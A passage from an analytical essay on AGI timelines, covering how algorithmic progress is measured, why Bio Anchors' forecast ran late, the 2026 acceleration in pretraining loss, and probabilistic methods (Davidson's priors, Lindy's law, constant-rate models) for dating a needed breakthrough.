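One partial solution is to measure the efficiency gain twice, at the new level of compute and at the old one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the better model, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ operations.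 The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that one, so the gain without any increase in compute is a factor of 2.5. Davidson guesses that companies usually report the first figure. The two figures can differ far more over a decade than over a year.

Scale also affects whether an idea was necessary. If an LSTM needs 352 times as much compute as a transformer, one as good as GPT-3 would have needed about 10²⁶ operations, and probably more, since the gap grows with compute. No developer could have afforded that in 2020. By 2026 a training run of that size was plausible, although 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of that year's Claude models, including the ones that advanced the frontier, used less. The transformer therefore looks like a conceptual breakthrough to someone who in 2015 doubted that machines would write good essays by 2020, but the case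 is weaker if the deadline was 2030. LSTMs would still have had the practical disadvantage of processing text one word at a time.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that the most effective AI methods in the long run are general ones that can use more computing power. Sutton finds the same pattern over 70 years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. More general methods then overtook these programs because they could use more computing power as it got cheaper. Sutton recommends two kinds of general method, search and learning.

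Search and learning also depend on ideas, such as Monte Carlo tree search and the transformer. This is compatible with Sutton's essay, in which he mainly argues that ideas that keep improving as computing power grows win over those that record what people already know. The results from Gundlach's team fit this view well, since the value of the two innovations responsible for most of the gain depends on scale. AlphaFold 2 fits less well, because it won with a specialised design and a small fraction of GPT-3's compute.

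So the essay gives little support to the view that AI needs no more ideas. It does suggest that a missing idea is likely to be general. Such an idea may not look impressive at first. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that helps mainly at large scale can seem minor, or even harmful, in small experiments, so researchers might publish a crucial idea years before anyone learns how useful it is.

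### How often does one idea break a trend?

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in dozens of technologies. It found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend, and about 50 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive and depended on a new idea, the nuclear chain reaction. But they also included the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, which stood out mainly because its builders chose to make it very large.

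Big jumps are probably rarer than these numbers suggest, because AI Impacts looked at many of the technologies after someone had proposed them as examples of such jumps. The group found no jump of ten years or more in image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet appeared, though it had only two years of earlier contest results to compare.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* concluded that, overall, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware (quoted in Hernandez and Brown, 2020, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*). Most improvements were small and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Grace, who wrote the study, suspected that these figures were optimistic because people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast.

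Gundlach's team describes a much less even history, with long periods of small refinements and rare design changes that bring very large gains. The two descriptions are compatible if the benefit of a big idea builds up over many years as budgets grow. The transformer brought a far larger benefit in 2023 than in 2017, so its effect looks like a steady trend. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a lasting change in the rate of progress, although they could easily have missed a modest one with the data they had. A forecaster who waits for a visible break in the trend could therefore fail to notice an important new idea when it arrives.

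### How Bio Anchors missed

Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report shows how much a forecast date can depend on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. She forecast when *transformative AI* would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute training such an AI would take, using comparisons such as the computation in a human brain. She then calculated when developers would have that much effective compute, which is compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. Her median date was in the 2050s.

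Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective that treats the forecast as one about AGI, compares her assumptions with later figures from Epoch AI:

| Growth per year | Bio Anchors | Epoch AI's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The retrospective puts the distance to cover at about 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. That takes about 22 years at the original growth rate of 3.6 times a year, and about 12 years at the corrected rate of 10.7. Correcting only the figure for methods gives 13 years, so most of the error comes from that one number. Cotra's date was later than this calculation gives, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow down. In 2025 John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which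 also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and its median date moved from 2043 to 2030. Nobody can yet say whether 2030 is right, but the original growth rates were clearly too low.

Cotra took her rate mainly from Hernandez and Brown. They found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with a 44th of the compute, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. She slowed the rate to a halving about every 32 months because she thought progress might be harder on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. Epoch AI's figure corresponds to a halving every seven and a half months.

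Measuring progress by the computing power needed to match AlexNet understates how much new methods help someone training the best model of the day. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) calculated how long it took for the computing power needed to reach different levels of accuracy to halve. It took 7.7 months for a network that gets 60% of pictures right, 5.4 months at 84%, and less than a month at 88%. The last figure may reflect the method of measurement more than actual progress, but the halving time clearly gets shorter as the target accuracy rises.

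Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She had allowed for a breakthrough that would make a previously infeasible task feasible, and Yudkowsky objected that some new approach would make the whole calculation irrelevant. According to the retrospective, no such shift had happened by 2026. Her date looks about 20 years too late because known methods improved much faster than she assumed, and that improvement required no single surprising idea.

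### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so loss is the best way to track progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the last of these typically gave the right next fragment a probability of 47%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

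Cotra now works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and contributed to its analysis of the figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to loss over time and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Loss would take almost seven years to fall from GPT-4's level to 0.76 at the earlier rate, and one year at the later rate. Under an ordinary scaling law, the decline should slow instead, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

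It is impossible to tell from the losses alone how much of this came from computing power, data or new methods. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user suggests a mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied all that research together and then trained with much more computing power. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

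The published numbers are consistent with it. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, almost as much as the first line shows for the whole period before February 2026. OpenAI's models must therefore have improved very little on this measure for much of the time between GPT-4 and Spud, and a slowdown before the break makes the later progress look steeper. If gw is right, the acceleration came from incremental engineering and scaling.

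Anthropic's figures suggest that OpenAI's catching up explains only part of the progress. Kaplan, who proposed the 2020 rule for dividing compute and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published losses for the company's models on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese news site 机器之心 reports a large drop in loss for an unreleased model from November. The Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times GPT-3's training compute, are so much better than GPT-3 that methods and data must have contributed a great deal.

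AI itself may have produced some of the improvements. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and attributed 80% of the increase to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the true share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing for their experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both doubles the speed. Finding new ideas therefore also takes computing, which makes the two harder to separate. Pachocki expects AI to contribute more soon, and thinks a rapid succession of fundamental advances in this stage of training is conceivable as early as 2027.

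Loss also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability, a difference due largely to reasoning training. In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall much faster while two broader measures of capability stayed on trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss does not measure.

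## How to turn a needed breakthrough into a date

If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, a forecaster who wants a date has to estimate how often such ideas turn up, how many are still missing, and how long developers will take to use them. McCarthy more or less declined to try when he gave his range of five to 500 years. Several people have since calculated an answer, but their results differ enormously, partly because they are forecasting slightly different things.

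### Counting the insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a research group, listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and built a forecasting model on the list. Its members assumed that AI advances by accumulating fundamental insights, and that more computing power cannot replace them. According to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, the group counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945. The user then guesses what fraction of the necessary insights people have already found, and extending the line gives a date for the last one.

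The arithmetic is simple if we ignore everything discovered before 1945. Call the fraction found f and the number of years since 1945 T. If insights keep arriving at the same rate, finding the rest will take

T × (1 − f) / f

years. In 2026 T is 81, so someone who thinks we have half of the insights should expect to wait another 81 years. At 80% the wait is about 20 years, and at 90% it is nine. The guess therefore decides the answer, and nobody has a good way of making it, because you can't count the ideas you haven't had.

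Users who don't want to name a single fraction can use a long-tailed probability distribution, which leaves a fair chance that AI needs many times more insights than anyone has found. As Epoch AI interprets it, the model then gives a 4% chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Epoch estimated some of the figures in its review by fitting a curve to the others. When its staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3% and Bio Anchors 50%. They noted that the straight line is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if extra money and people speed up discovery.

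The estimated rate of breakthroughs also depends on which developments are counted. In the online discussion *what were the biggest discoveries innovations in ai and ml*, one person answered that the two big ones were reverse-mode automatic differentiation, an efficient way to work out how each parameter affects the error, and the use of graphics chips. Others named Deep Blue, AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-2. Deep Blue was mostly scaling and engineering, so counting it as a conceptual breakthrough would make the rate too high.

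### Starting from failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson tried to forecast AGI without guessing how much of the work is finished. He asked what it would be reasonable to believe about when AGI would arrive if you had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort had gone into it and that AGI had not arrived. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

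He started with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of something that has never happened. If each year counts as a trial, the chance of success after n failed years is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 20%. But the rule would have given AI's founders a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

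Davidson therefore lowered the starting point. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then in the version he mostly uses, the chance after n failures is

1 / (N + n)

His best guess for N was about 300. Sixty-four years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036. That chance is 9% if N is 100 and 1.5% if N is 1,000. He chose this range by looking at other hard problems. For example, 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually achieved had taken a median of 75 years, and mathematicians had solved about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures a year. He called all these comparisons fairly weak.

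Davidson also tried two definitions of a trial other than a year. One counted each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and the other counted each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so these definitions allow many more trials before 2036. His central estimate rises to 8% for researchers' work and 15% for compute. He gave the three versions equal weight, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

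Davidson also tried models in which AGI takes several steps in a fixed order. In these models, the chance of success is very low in the early decades, then rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two, since they include no information about how many steps remain. His method therefore gives no estimate of how much longer AGI would take if it needed three more ideas rather than one.

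The method also leaves out how good AI has become, a weakness Davidson listed. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) adds that the method is unsuitable for anyone who knows what fraction of the work is complete, which the Median Group had tried to estimate. Leaving out AI's progress probably made the forecast too high for the near term in 2021, as Davidson thought, but makes it too low by 2026. In the calendar-year version, six more years without AGI reduce the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, although in those years AI won olympiad gold and helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed the 8% among notable forecasts. There is now a great deal of evidence, and Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point for people to adjust when they looked at it.

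### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander uses a very similar formula but gets a much shorter wait. His May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* responds to the argument that language models can never become AGI, so AI needs a new paradigm, and AGI is therefore too far off to worry about. He grants that AI needs a new paradigm and disputes only the last step.

Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to today's models as neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human ratings (2022), and models that reason step by step before answering (2024). He asks how far back you would have to go to find the common ancestor of language models and AGI. LeCun would keep deep learning but not language models, so on his view AI needs a breakthrough about as big as the transformer. Someone who thinks deep learning is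 the wrong approach would say AI needs a bigger one.

To estimate the wait, Alexander uses *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that comedians at a New York delicatessen applied to the runs of shows. It says that something which has lasted for T years will probably last about T more. In symbols, the chance of waiting longer than t more years is

T / (T + t)

where T is the time since the last comparable advance. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than nine further years is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of an equally big advance within three years. The first and last rows of this table extend his method to other advances on his list.

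| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 71% |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 24% |
| Networks with several layers | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 8% |

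Alexander notes that the people who expect language models alone to reach AGI mostly expect it in about three to five years too, so even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving about as soon. This seems like a good answer to people who treat a missing idea as a guarantee of safety. The same formula also gives a 10% chance that the next breakthrough comparable to the transformer will take more than 81 years.

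Davidson's formula has the same shape. With N at 300 and after 64 failures, the chance of waiting more than t years is 363/(363 + t), so his T is 363, compared with nine for Alexander. The gap is that large because Davidson's formula is about AGI itself, while Alexander's is about the next advance of a certain size, which he assumes will be the one AGI needs. But the transformer, chatbots and step-by-step reasoning all arrived without producing AGI, and the next advance might not produce it either.

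### When the rule fails

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same formula under another name in 1993 and applied it to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species. The physicist Carlton Caves thought this was a mistake, and his *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) showed that the usual derivations are flawed and that the rule makes sense only for something with no identifiable time scale.

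In 1999 Caves tested Gott's confidence in his rule by asking people in his own department about their pets and picking out the six dogs that were more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that each dog would not, giving Gott two-to-one odds. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. Anyone who knows how long dogs live can make a better estimate than 50% for a 12-year-old dog, even though about half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives.

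Another of Caves's examples is closer to waiting for a breakthrough. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If each of the 30 clubs has an equal chance every year, their chance was 26%. They won in 2005. One title proves very little, but the example shows how the rule can underestimate the probability of an event that has a fairly steady chance each year.

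It is hard to say whether AI research has a time scale of this kind. The gaps on Alexander's list since 2010 are seven, five and two years, which look more like a time scale than the 43 years before that. A forecaster who trusts those gaps could use them to estimate when a needed breakthrough will come.

### A constant rate

The simplest way to use the gaps is to assume that advances arrive at random, at a steady average rate of r a year. The chance of exactly k advances in t years is then

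e^(−rt) × (rt)^k / k!

where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Alexander's list has three advances in the 16 years after 2010, so r is 3/16, or about one every five years. Over five years rt is 0.94. The chance of no advance at all is e^(−0.94), or 39%, which leaves 61% for at least one. The chance of at least two is 24%, and of at least three is 7%. Over ten years these figures rise to 85%, 56% and 29%.

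The number of missing ideas therefore matters as much as the rate of discovery. In 2025, Hassabis, who thought AGI would probably need one or two more breakthroughs, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. This model gives a 24% to 61% chance of finding that many in five years, so his two guesses are at least consistent.

The choice of list matters just as much. The transformer was a new idea to anyone forecasting in 2015, but the two later entries are weaker candidates for a conceptual breakthrough, because chatbots and reasoning models mostly combined known methods. These are the chances within five years on three ways of counting:

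| Advances that count | Average gap | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, chatbots, step-by-step reasoning (since 2010) | 5 years | 61% | 24% | 7% |
| Transformer only (since 2010) | 16 years | 27% | 4% | Under 1% |
| All five that followed the first neural networks (about 70 years) | 14 years | 30% | 5% | Under 1% |

Even if the list were perfect, three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, three advances in 16 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 26 years to one every two years. The chance of at least one advance within five years could therefore be between 18% and 94%.

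### What could change the rate

All of these methods use the past as a guide, but there are good reasons to think the future will differ. Some of those reasons suggest an earlier date and others a later one.

Ideas may get harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, and compares the one in which progress slows to the discovery of antibiotics. Researchers found new antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then less often as existing methods had fewer easy discoveries left to make. The report compares the scenario in which progress accelerates to DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because people kept inventing new ways to do it. Alexander argues that a growing field also gains researchers, which usually offsets the increasing difficulty, so the gaps between advances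 stay about the same. He expects AI research to do better than that because the number of researchers has grown unusually fast and AI itself will soon contribute.

Evidence from 2026 supports him on that last point. One of Davidson's comparisons was with mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. AI then settled hundreds of open problems within months, including several of the most famous. If AI has a similar effect on AI research, a rate based on 2010 to 2026 will be much too low. It might not, since results in AI research can take much longer to check than proofs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said in February that there was minimal empirical understanding of how far AI would speed up its own development. There is more evidence now, but researchers still disagree about how much of the recent speed-up AI caused.

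New ideas also take time to exploit. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives several reasons, including that small experiments can miss ideas that help mainly at large scale and that developers have to adapt a new method to their chips and software. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander answers that most of those years were spent scaling up, and that companies now have enormous computing power ready for the next idea. The delay varied a lot among the cases in earlier sections. Monte Carlo tree search needed ten years and the help of neural networks to beat a Go champion, while reasoning models went from their first release to an olympiad gold medal in ten months. The reasoning models are probably the better guide because they are more recent and come from the companies that would be doing the work.

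This table shows what such changes do to the five-year figures, starting from three advances in 16 years:

| Assumption | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past rate continues | 61% | 24% | 7% |
| Rate halves | 37% | 8% | 1% |
| Rate doubles | 85% | 56% | 29% |
| Past rate, but the last idea takes two years to exploit | 43% | 11% | 2% |

Alexander also makes an argument that no formula captures. He thinks companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried out the proposals they already had lying around, after which progress would resume where it left off. There is some support for this. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a published debate, took the release of OpenAI's o1 as a sign that the leading companies can change their methods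 when returns diminish. (The same person admits to expecting superintelligence in decades after talking to some friends and within single-digit years after talking to others.)

But a field can also get stuck for years. Protein structure prediction stalled for about ten years before 2012, and image classifiers were still easy to fool after more than ten years of work. Neither field had nearly as much money or computing power as AI companies have today, so such a long wait now seems less likely, though a few months may well be optimistic.

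The hardest objection to answer is that the missing idea may be unlike the earlier ones. Alexander's list contains only ideas that people did find, all on the path that led to language models. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so one they haven't found in 70 years may be harder than the average entry on the list. Byrnes's version of continual learning could be an example. You can allow for this in Alexander's method by moving down his table to an older ancestor, where the chance within five years falls to 24% or 8%, but the method has no rule for choosing the row.

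The *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious than Alexander. It calls fundamental conceptual breakthroughs rare and hard to predict because there are so few past examples. It says that if current AI needs a major one to overcome its limitations, "it could take many years". That warning is fair, but it is compatible with nearly every number in this section. Alexander's own formula gives an even chance that the next breakthrough comparable to the transformer is more than nine years away. The report's 2026 edition lists the absence of major algorithmic breakthroughs as one possible cause of a complete stall, in which AI in 2030 could do little more than in 2025, but progress in 2026 has already exceeded that scenario.

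### Allowing for both possibilities

Nobody knows whether AGI needs a breakthrough, so a forecaster has to allow for both answers. If q is the chance that it does, the chance of AGI by a given date is

(1 − q) × A + q × B

where A is the chance of AGI by then if it needs no breakthrough, and B is the chance if it does. A is less than 100% because scaling known methods could still take too long or cost too much.

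The constant-rate model can supply a rough value for B. Suppose the date is five years away, and AGI is equally likely to need one, two or three new ideas. The average of 61%, 24% and 7% is 31%. If there is also a four-in-five chance that developers can exploit the ideas in time, B is about 25%. Take A to be 60%. These inputs are only for illustration, but they show how the parts fit together:

| Chance that AGI needs a breakthrough (q) | A | B | Overall chance |
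|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 60% | 25% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| 80% | 60% | 0% | 12% |

In the second row, someone has been half persuaded that language models are enough, and the total rises by about ten points. In the third row, they haven't changed their mind about that, but they now think the search for new ideas will go twice as fast. This raises B to about 45% and increases the total more than the change in q did. The effect of q is proportional to the difference between A and B. If finding the missing ideas would take no longer than scaling up the old ones, whether AGI needs new ideas doesn't affect the date.

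The last row is the old inference from "AI needs a breakthrough" to "not for a long time". It amounts to setting B at zero, and very little in AI's history since 2010 justifies doing so for five years or more.

Most public argument is about q. The 76% in the AAAI survey is evidence about q but not about B. In November 2026, though, Patel changed his mind about B. He still thought an important ability was missing, but he now expected AI to help find it. Erdil's later date comes mostly from a low A.
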